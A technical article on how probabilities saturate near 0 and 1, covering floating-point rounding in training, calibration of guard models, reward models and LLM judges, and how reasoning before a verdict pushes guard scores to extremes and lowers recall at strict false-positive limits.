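Many programs keep probabilities away from 0 and 1 by clamping them, for example to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. Clamping doesn't change probabilities inside this range, but the clamped value is constant on either side of it, so the gradient there is 0.

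For a harmless prompt, the gradient is nearly 1 at a logit of 13 but exactly 0 at 14, just past the clamp, even though the error is larger there. This does no harm when someone is only scoring finished forecasts. In training, however, it means that the model's most confident mistakes produce no correction, at least until other examples bring the logit back into range.

A clamp can also fail without raising an error. A developer might choose an upper limit of 1 − 10^(−8), but float32 has no value between 0.99999994 and 1, so the limit rounds to 1 and the clamp doesn't keep scores below 1. In bfloat16, even a limit of 0.999 rounds to 1.

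### When a correct answer loses part of its gradient

The log-sum-exp trick prevents overflow, but it still adds small numbers to 1. Suppose the correct answer has a raw score of 9 and two wrong answers each have −9. After the trick subtracts the highest score, the wrong answers' exponentials add up to about 0.00000003. Float32 rounds the sum of this and 1 to exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient on the correct answer both become exactly 0. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. The two wrong answers keep their tiny gradients because the program computes those without adding 1.

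A zero gradient on a correct answer is nearly harmless for plain gradient descent, but it can cause trouble with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. According to Barron and colleagues, these averages shrink toward 0 once every example is past the limit. When a few examples slip back below the limit, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step.

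In one of their experiments, a small network was trained on modular arithmetic in float32 with no penalty on large weights, and its test accuracy fell from 61% to 23% when it hit the limit. With a corrected loss, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. The correction keeps the 1 out of the sum and uses log1p, which computes ln(1+x) accurately for small x. Prieto and colleagues had already found that generalisation stopped when the collapse began, and that this happened earlier in float32 than in float64.

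Both sets of experiments used small networks that had memorised their training data. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme scores are uncommon in standard large-scale training. This is more reassuring for float32 than for bfloat16, where the limit is 5.5.

### When an interface hides the score

Developers who use a model through a company's interface may be unable to see its token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as content moderators and calculated the confidence of each verdict from the log-probabilities of two answer letters. OpenAI's interface does not return these for gpt-5.4-mini, so Hu could record only the verdict and a written confidence score from 1 to 10, a much coarser measure.

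Other interfaces may return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. If "safe" has nearly all the probability, "unsafe" may not be listed. Recording its probability as 0 makes its logit minus infinity. But the list still gives an upper bound. If the last token listed has a probability of 0.000001, "unsafe" can't have more than that, so its logit is below about −13.8.

When both labels are on the list, the useful digits are in the log-probability of the less likely one. At a logit of −10, the log-probability of "safe" is −0.000045, which rounds to 0 at four decimal places, while that of "unsafe" rounds to −10.0000.

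### Two engines, two probabilities

Rounding also affects reinforcement learning, where developers usually run the same language model on two pieces of software. A fast inference engine generates the answers, and a training engine recomputes the probability of each token to calculate the gradient. The engines use the same weights but add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so their probabilities differ.

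Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, show that the differences fall mainly on unlikely tokens. If no raw score differs by more than a small amount ε between the engines, the log-probability of a token with probability p differs by at most about

2ε(1 − p).

With ε = 0.05, this is 0.0001 for a token with a probability of 0.999, but almost 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.001. The inference engine also tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rare tokens it samples, because it is more likely to pick a rare token when a rounding error has raised its probability. Li and colleagues suggest leaving the least likely tokens out of both sampling and training.

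On the logit scale, the mismatch looks much the same for all tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference between the two engines' logits for each sampled token. Its spread changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p ranged over six orders of magnitude. If the training engine's logit is higher by δ, the ratio of its probability to the inference engine's is

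p + (1 − p)e^δ,

where p is the training engine's probability. A difference of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.006 when p is 0.99 and 1.64 when p is 0.01.

Small errors add up over a long answer. *Relax*, a description of a training system, reports an average gap in log-probability between engines of 0.0122 per token for Qwen3-4B in bfloat16 and 0.0016 in float16. If every gap in a 1,000-token answer were in the same direction, the engines' probabilities for the whole answer would differ by a factor of about 200,000 in bfloat16 and 5 in float16. In practice, many of the gaps cancel.

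Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that bfloat16 is the root cause of many failed training runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a standard method in bfloat16, accuracy peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed. In float16, a simple method reached 99%. Before the collapses, some tokens had a probability near 1 in one of the two engines (training or inference) and near 0 in the other.

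Other results suggest that the format is only part of the explanation. In the *Relax* (2026) experiment, float16 learned faster at first, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) kept bfloat16 and stopped the collapse in four models by changing only where the training engine rounds intermediate results in the step that encodes token positions. This reduced the mismatch by just 3% to 22% in the three models where they measured it, so the mismatch's overall size can't be the only thing that matters.

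The usual check also misses a mismatch between the weights being trained and the weights used to write answers. The training engine keeps its weights in float32 and sends a bfloat16 copy to the inference engine. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that most updates are too small to change the rounded copy. Only 0.4% to 0.5% of its weights changed at each step, and the model writing the answers lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. In one test, a single update raised the accuracy of a float32 copy from 17% to 84%, while the bfloat16 copy was still at 19% after three updates. The usual check compares two probabilities that both come from the rounded weights, so it doesn't detect the lag. Gao and Gao instead round each weight up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct, and compute the loss on that same rounded copy.

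Rounding can also distort corrections for the mismatch between the engines. Yu and colleagues weight each token's gradient by the ratio of the engines' probabilities for it and cap that ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.9999, the cap is 1.00023, and the stored log-probabilities are too coarse to represent such a small difference from 1. The cap therefore cut off rounding errors instead of real differences. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 29.0% with this cap, 31.0% without any correction, and 34.8% when they kept 1 − p from falling below 0.005 in the formula.

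## How often are near-certain verdicts wrong?

Near-certain verdicts are wrong far more often than their probabilities imply. In one comparison, three general-purpose language models averaged about 99% confidence when judging whether content was harmful, but were wrong 14% to 21% of the time. Guard models are better calibrated on average, but their calibration varies widely between benchmarks and is much worse on jailbreak prompts. There is less evidence about reward models, and most of it doesn't measure human agreement.

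### General models and guards on the same items

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark contains about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, from seven public safety benchmarks. Six general-purpose models answered the same question about each item, choosing (A) to flag it or (B) to leave it alone. Confidence is the larger of the two option probabilities, so it is never below 0.5.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table's fourth column is average confidence estimated this way. The fifth is each model's error rate on the half of its verdicts in which it was most confident.

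| Model | Wrong verdicts | ECE | Estimated average confidence | Wrong in most confident half | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 12.6% | 99.0% | 4.4% | 1.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 16.8% | 99.5% | 8.4% | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 19.5% | 99.0% | 8.4% | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 19.7% | 94.2% | 12.0% | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 12.7% | 80.5% | 24.7% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 36.8% | 90.4% | 33.2% | 1.42 |

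Confidence carries some information, since every model made fewer mistakes in its most confident half. But all six have a worse log loss than the 0.69 they would get by always answering 0.5. If correct verdicts contributed nothing to the loss, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong verdicts would have an average loss of 11.9, which means a probability of about one in 150,000 for the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B's would average 3.1, or about one in 21. Llama has the highest ECE because it is wrong so often, even though its mistakes are much less extreme than Qwen's.

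Hu also tested four guard models on six of the seven benchmarks. Average ECE was 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. The benchmarks named after WildGuard and Aegis overlap with those models' training data, which gave them an advantage. Without those benchmarks, the guards averaged 13%.

Differences in policy may explain some of the guards' errors. ShieldGemma flagged 3.8% of benign items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so some of those misses may be correct under that policy.

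### Errors in one direction

Llama-3.1-8B correctly flagged 92% of the harmful items, but it also flagged 85% of the benign ones. Its confidence was around 0.9 for both classes, which was about right for the harmful items but far too high for the benign ones, where only 15% of its verdicts were correct. Hu computed the ECE separately for each class and found 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones.

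The pooled ECE of 0.368 combines these two results, so it doesn't show which class has the problem. It would be much lower on a benchmark with mostly harmful items, even though the model would treat each item the same way. OLMo-2-7B has the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. It misses 54% of harmful content despite its low pooled ECE of 0.127.

Class-conditional ECE can be misleading too, because a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on it. Suppose a model gives 100 prompts a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and 90 of them are. Its pooled ECE is 0. But it is right about all the harmful prompts and wrong about all the benign ones, each time with a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is 0.1 on the harmful prompts and 0.9 on the benign ones. A high class-conditional ECE is therefore evidence of miscalibration only if the pooled ECE is also high,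 as it is for Llama.

An operator knows the verdict but not the true class, so it also helps to calculate error rates separately for each verdict. Llama's error rates imply that about 52% of its flags were correct on this balanced set. If only 1% of items were harmful, about 1% of its flags would be correct. A flag is only 1.09 times as likely for a harmful item as for a benign one, so even a flag with a confidence of 0.9 provides almost no evidence of harm.

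Part of that confidence came from the answer's position rather than the content. When Hu swapped the letters so that (B) meant "flag", Llama's false-positive rate on safe prompts that sound dangerous, from the XSTest benchmark, fell from 97% to 33%.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, including Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. On the 1,725 prompts of the WildGuardMix test set, these three gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 28.6%, 20.5% and 19.7%, respectively. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if a guard is overconfident throughout, its error rate is at least as high as its ECE. On that assumption, each of the three was wrong on at least about a fifth of the prompts.

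A high ECE can occur without overconfidence. Liu and colleagues describe the two Aegis guards and another guard, MD-Judge, as not overconfident in their full set of calibration plots, but the Aegis guards still had average ECEs of about 22% on prompts.

The results also varied greatly between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 6.3% on HarmBench prompts, but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The first two contain only harmful prompts, while about 70% of the third is harmless. A guard that flags too many prompts as harmful would produce this pattern. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's dataset but 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts, probably because it classified most of those harmful prompts as safe with high confidence.

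On the 602-item jailbreak set, the six guards that can classify prompts had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 34.9% and 69.3%, averaging 51%. When the guards judged the responses instead, their ECEs were between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do.

WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the jailbreak prompts, and confident mistakes can't explain most of it. Its F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If the ECE and F1 figures are both correct, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Making every verdict less confident would then worsen WildGuard's calibration on these prompts.

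### When the input changes

Some safety classifiers are small models whose input is an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Updating the language model changes the embeddings, even if the classifier stays the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, using a balanced sample of 10,000 online comments. They then perturbed the test embeddings to simulate an update.

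The ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. Confidence was above 80% in 72% of the wrong verdicts, and verdicts with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. An operator who monitored average confidence might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working.

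Logistic regression computes a logit w · z + b from an embedding z. Noise ε in the embedding adds w · ε to the logit, which can reverse its sign and leave it at least as far from 0. The sigmoid turns a logit far from 0 into a probability near 0 or 1, even if the training data contained nothing like that embedding.

The perturbations were larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates. The noise therefore has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, and rotates an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. They also report a similar collapse when every embedding moves in the same direction, which is hard to explain because such a shift changes all the logits of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect their order. The experiment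 is better evidence that confidence can stay high after a classifier fails than that ordinary model updates cause such failures.

Guard models can also give confident verdicts based on the wrong part of their input. *Safety Reconstructed* used 250 matched pairs, each with the same safe response attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and asked guards to judge only the response. Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" was 0.39 higher with the unsafe prompt, and WildGuard's was 0.29 higher. The average changed by less than 0.02 for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses.

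In another test, the researchers revealed XSTest prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. The unsafe probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a short phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made the request harmless. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a response also changes its score, especially in smaller guards.

### Scoring the text instead of the label

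*Safety Reconstructed* proposes a different kind of guard, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the text. Its score is

s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe).

If the text has a log-probability of −52 given "unsafe" and −55 given "safe", the difference s is 3. When both labels are equally common, s is the logit, and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.95. If unsafe prompts are rarer than safe ones, the probability is lower.

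LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right:

1. It hides a random 15% of the tokens in the text.
2. It computes the log-probability of the hidden tokens once with the label "unsafe" in view and once with "safe".
3. It scales both results up to the length of the whole text.
4. It repeats this for three random selections, averages the results for each label and subtracts one average from the other.

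Training applies log loss to the sigmoid of s, so the usual pressure toward extreme scores remains. A second loss term rewards the model for predicting the text itself given the correct label. The researchers argue that this makes it harder for the model to rely on a few suspicious words, because it has to account for all of the text.

Across seven benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Its log loss was also lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.48. Llama Guard 3, an ordinary verdict-token guard, came close on ECE with 0.0951, but its log loss was 0.47.

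The paper also measures an overconfident-error rate, the share of all examples that a guard misclassifies with confidence above 90%. This rate is more relevant to near-certain verdicts than ECE, but it understates how often they are wrong because its denominator includes less confident verdicts. If 7% of all examples are confident errors and 70% of verdicts have confidence above 90%, one in ten of those confident verdicts is wrong. LLaDA-Guard had a low overconfident-error rate, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher.

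Some of Qwen3Guard's disadvantage may come from its policy, since it was run in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. Its ECE was highest on OpenAI's moderation dataset and on a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. It is also unclear how much of LLaDA-Guard's better calibration comes from scoring the text, because the comparison with predicting the label directly from the same weights covers ranking and F1 scores but not calibration. With direct prediction, the average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, fell from 0.916 to 0.889.

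### Reward models

Most calibration studies of reward models compare the predicted preference with a benchmark's single correct answer. Published results on RewardBench vary widely:

- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives an ECE of 26.7% for the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two trained reward models of the same size.
- *RewardUQ* (2026) reports ECEs below 10% for several kinds of reward model, after choosing settings that kept the ECE below 5% on other data. The smaller models' probabilities clustered near 0.5, so saturation was not their problem.

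*WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3% on RM-Bench, but only after rescaling the margins with a fit to half of the data. This shows that the margins help predict accuracy, but not that the sigmoid of the raw margin is calibrated.

On the harder benchmark RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that more accurate reward models tended to be better calibrated, though with exceptions. The link was strong for safety and weak for maths. The paper suggests that a small slip can make a maths answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to whether the answer is correct.

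*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the log loss of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, the model was right 48.8% of the time and had a log loss of 1.04, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Even if all of the loss came from the pairs it got wrong, their average loss would be 2.0, which corresponds to giving the better response a probability of 13%. The model was clearly overconfident on these pairs, but its typical mistake was far from saturated.

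Very few studies compare a reward model's probabilities with how much people agree. Zhang and colleagues come closest, by comparing pairs of answers that people disagreed about with pairs they agreed about. *CHARM* (2025) compares whole language models instead of individual pairs. It uses a reward model to calculate how often one language model's answers should beat another's, and compares this with the win rate expected from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The reward model overvalued some language models' answers.

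Neither comparison can show whether a preference probability of 0.99 is accurate. Five annotators will all choose the same response 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance of preferring it, and 95% of the time if the chance is 99%. A unanimous vote is therefore only weak evidence that the chance is 99% rather than 90%.

### The last 1% of the scale

ECE is a poor measure of calibration at the most extreme scores because it groups them with less extreme ones. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, so their top bin runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose it contains 500 verdicts with a confidence of 0.94, all correct, and 500 with a confidence of 0.9999, of which 30 are wrong. Average confidence and accuracy are both about 97%, so the bin adds almost nothing to the ECE. But 6% of the nearly certain verdicts are wrong, 600 times the 0.01% that their scores imply.

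Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but ECE would still give little weight to errors at the top of the scale. A guard that reports 0.9999 when the correct probability is 0.99 makes 100 times as many mistakes as its scores imply, but its ECE is only about 1%. Log loss is more sensitive to such errors. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower ECE than the largest Qwen3Guard, 12.7% against 13.8%, but a much higher log loss, 1.69 against 0.48, most likely because its scores were far more extreme when it was wrong.

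ECE also doesn't measure whether an operator can usefully adjust the threshold. If a guard gave every input a score of exactly 0 or 1 and was right 97% of the time, its ECE would be just 3%, but moving the threshold between 0 and 1 would never change a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When its FPR was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

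Benchmark labels aren't reliable enough to check the last 1% either. Hu had two language models relabel 150 Safety-Flag items, and their agreement with the original labels works out to roughly 93% and 95%. On the items from Aegis, agreement was only about 80% and 84%. When a guard with a confidence of 0.999 disagrees with such a label, the label may be wrong. Labeling mistakes could explain some of the errors in the table of general-purpose models, but probably not most.

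Even with perfect labels, these benchmarks are too small to check a score of 0.9999, which implies an error rate of 0.01%. If a guard made no mistakes on 1,400 items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 verdicts without a mistake.

The difference between a probability of 0.00001 and 0.00002 can matter in monitoring, because among a million prompts a day it means 20 harmful prompts instead of 10. Thies and colleagues doubt that anyone would care about the same difference for an extremely unlikely ranking of ten items, which is reasonable for rankings.

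## What happens to scores when the model reasons first or states a number?

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This can make the verdict more accurate, but it pushes the scores of both right and wrong verdicts toward 0 and 1, so a strict limit on false alarms lowers recall far more than it would without the reasoning. A model asked to write its confidence as a number uses only a few numbers, and no threshold can separate cases with the same number.

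### The same models with and without reasoning

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models on two tasks. In safety classification, the model decides whether a prompt or response is safe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether a reference text supports an answer. Five of the models were ordinary language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three were models that reason by default. The other three were each fine-tuned for one of the tasks: an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier trained on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning, and two versions of the hallucination detector Lynx.

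Chegini and colleagues tested each model with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model received the start of an answer that broke off just before the label, and they read the raw scores of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. They inserted an empty reasoning block to keep the reasoning models from reasoning in this mode. With reasoning, the model finished its chain of reasoning first, and they then added the same opening and read the same two scores. Both modes therefore give a probability for the verdict token.

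The table gives some of the results in percent, with reasoning first and without reasoning second. Accuracy is for a threshold of 0.5.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), safety | 80.2 / 81.9 | 22.3 / 39.9 | 54.9 / 63.4 |
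| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 | 69.1 / 65.6 |

The fine-tuned safety classifier was more accurate when it reasoned first, but it caught about a third as many unsafe texts at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, recall fell from 21.2% to zero on HarmBench and from 78.2% to zero on XSTest, two of the nine datasets.

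The gain in safety accuracy is weaker evidence for reasoning than it appears, because the classifier ordered its scores better without reasoning. Its ROC-AUC, which measures that ordering, was 0.855 with reasoning and 0.884 without. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% while the ROC-AUC fell from 0.950 to 0.921. The accuracy without reasoning was lower there because 0.5 was a poor threshold for those scores, perhaps because the classifier had been trained on examples with reasoning.

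Na (2026) avoided that mismatch in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same data, once with the reasoning and once with the labels alone. The average F1 scores were nearly equal, at 81.35 and 81.42 respectively.

The benefit of reasoning is clearer in hallucination detection, where it raised QwQ-32B's ROC-AUC from 0.889 to 0.921. The overall ranking improved, but recall at 1% FPR fell by more than 12 percentage points. The ranking got worse only among the highest scores, which is where a strict FPR limit puts the threshold.

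### Why wrong verdicts end up among the surest

At a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned safety classifier with reasoning flagged 76.9% of unsafe texts and 15.3% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 of each, that is 769 correct flags and 153 false alarms. Limiting false alarms to 1% of safe texts allows only 10, so the threshold must rise enough to exclude the other 143. If correct flags and false alarms had the same distribution of scores, the higher threshold would also exclude 93% of the correct flags, leaving a recall of about 5%. The measured recall was only slightly better, at 13.8%, so among flagged texts the score did little to separate correct flags from false alarms.

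To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the label probabilities at that point. In one example, Llama 3 8B gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end, a rise of 6.9 in the logit. The average probability over all the false alarms climbed steadily in each of the four settings they plotted and ended close to 1.

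Part of that climb comes from averaging only the texts that ended as false alarms, because their average must end above 0.5. That doesn't explain why it ends near 1, however. Across all texts, scores were also more extreme with reasoning. Most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, many were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have less extreme scores.

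Extreme scores lower recall only if they change the order of the texts. Reasoning can change that order by raising a safe text's logit from −2.3 to 4.6, above those of unsafe texts that used to outrank it. Chegini and colleagues also plotted QwQ-32B's scores on the logit scale, where saturation doesn't hide differences, and found that reasoning gave more of the safe texts very high scores, so using logits instead of probabilities would not have solved the problem.

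A likely reason is that the label probability means something different after a chain of reasoning. If the chain has concluded that a request is harmful, the word "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the conclusion was. For an input x and possible chains r, the model's overall probability is

P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r).

Suppose seven in ten chains conclude "unsafe" and give that label a probability of 0.999, while the other three give it 0.001. The overall probability is 0.70, but anyone who runs a single chain sees 0.999 or 0.001.

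*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that models that grade answers also lose their initial uncertainty once they commit to one line of reasoning. When GPT-4o graded answers in the RewardBench benchmark, the standard deviation of its grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

Averaging over many reasoning chains would restore some of the lost uncertainty, but perhaps not much. Na resampled a guard model's reasoning and found that the majority verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. So on most inputs nearly every chain reaches the same verdict, and averaging would leave those scores close to 0 or 1. These inputs probably include many of the false alarms, since false alarms are more common than changed verdicts.

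Na also tested a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the guard's hidden states. The probe's confidence in a harmful verdict was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the end. This may be compatible with the climbing curves, because the probe measures what the hidden states encode, while Chegini and colleagues measured the probability of the label word, and only for false alarms. The hidden states may encode a verdict early, and the probability of the label word may then rise as the guard generates reasons for it.

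### An extreme case and an exception

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a later paper by Na, the guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 has 3 billion parameters, reads text and images, and writes about 238 tokens before each verdict. A guard that caught 80% of harmful content at its usual threshold would catch about 8% if it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

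This result comes from one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks. The experiments also ran in bfloat16, whose coarse steps near 1 may have created some of the ties. Na's text-only experiments gave a similar result, with recall at 1% FPR of 10.1% for a reasoning guard and 44.8% for a small classifier that outputs only labels. Those two models have different architectures, so the comparison is less clean than the one by Chegini and colleagues.

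Reasoning doesn't always lower recall at strict limits. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 also improved by more than 35 percentage points. Chegini and colleagues note that QwQ-32B rarely raised false alarms on this dataset. With reasoning, its FPR at a threshold of 0.5 was only 2.4%, so reaching 1% meant excluding a little more than half of the false alarms, compared with 93% in the safety example.

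The fine-tuned Lynx models were better without reasoning even on CovidQA. With reasoning, Lynx-8B had a recall of 57.4% at 1% FPR and 93.6% at 3%. Without it, recall was 68.8% at 1% FPR and 75.0% at 3%. The sharp rise with reasoning is typical of scores that pile up at one end, where a slightly looser FPR limit can add many correct flags at once. Reasoning is therefore least risky when the model's ordinary FPR is already near or below the limit.

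### When the model writes its confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which is useful when an interface doesn't show the token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and compared the stated confidence with the label probabilities under the same prompt.

| Average recall at 1% FPR, nine safety datasets | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
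|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Written confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with reasoning. The two kinds of score still ranked the texts similarly overall, with average rank correlations above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the zero recall to the model writing only a few distinct values. If 3% of safe texts share the highest value, a threshold at that value has a false positive rate of 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

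Even perfectly calibrated numbers can fail in this way. Suppose a guard writes one of two probabilities of harm for each of 2,000 prompts:

| Written probability | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 26 | 95.1% |
| 34% | 500 | 974 | 33.9% |

The first guard's expected calibration error is about 0.1%. But flagging every prompt it scores at 95% gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.6%, so under a 1% limit it can flag nothing and has zero recall. A second guard might put nearly all its token probabilities above 0.99 or below 0.01 and be wrong far more often than those probabilities imply. If 300 of the harmful prompts still score higher than all but ten of the harmless ones, its recall at 1% FPR is 30%, better than the first guard's despite its worse calibration.

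Written numbers are sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 decide which of two answers was better. The probabilities it wrote had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for those taken from its tokens. But written numbers aren't reliable in general. When Landesberg asked for ranges meant to contain the right score 95% of the time, they contained it only 74% of the time.

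### Ties and ceilings in LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. Developers often have it grade several answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest grade, which works only if the grades differ.

In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different grades, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% in the reference scores that stood in for true quality. Picking the answer with the highest grade, and breaking ties at random, achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have brought.

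The usual check, the correlation between grades and reference scores across all answers, would not have revealed this. That correlation was 0.47, but much of it came from prompts on which all four answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, it was 0.27. Ties were only part of the problem. Even on pairs where both GPT-5 and the reference had a preference, they agreed just 67.6% of the time.

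Grades can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models grade solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while the two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, put most of their grades near 10. Each Qwen3 model graded 53% of the wrong solutions above its own average for the problem.

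It is hard to tell how much this ceiling lowers a judge's ROC-AUC. The larger Qwen3 judge had a ROC-AUC of 69.5%, against 71.4% for the larger GPT-OSS judge, but the models also differ in other ways. Son and colleagues averaged 64 grades for each solution, which would have separated many solutions that tied at 10 in a single run. The ceiling would probably lower ROC-AUC more for a developer who asks for only one grade.

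### How much the remedies recover

The simplest remedy for the saturation that reasoning causes is to score each text with and without reasoning and average the two probabilities. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. It probably helps because the reasoning score separates texts coarsely, and the score without reasoning ranks those that reasoning scores alike. If two texts both score 0.999 with reasoning but 0.3 and 0.8 without it, their averages are 0.65 and 0.90. Averaging logits could instead let tiny differences between the reasoning scores decide the order, since 0.999 and 0.99999 are about twice as far apart in logits as 0.3 and 0.8.

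Chegini and colleagues say that averaging the two modes consistently matches or beats the better one in hallucination detection with QwQ-32B. Their safety results are weaker. Across five ordinary language models, averaging changed recall at 1% FPR by between −3.1 and +1.3 percentage points compared with no reasoning. It mostly kept the reasoning mode's accuracy, so it suits an operator who needs both good accuracy at the default threshold and good recall at a strict one. An operator who needs only recall at a strict threshold could skip the reasoning and the extra computation it requires.

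Another remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least, say, 90% certain. On the ToxicChat dataset, this raised recall at 1% FPR with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction must have changed the order of the scores, because lowering them all without reordering them would have left recall at a fixed FPR unchanged. Perhaps fewer reasoning chains ended in a confident "unsafe" based on weak evidence. Even so, the models still did better overall without reasoning.

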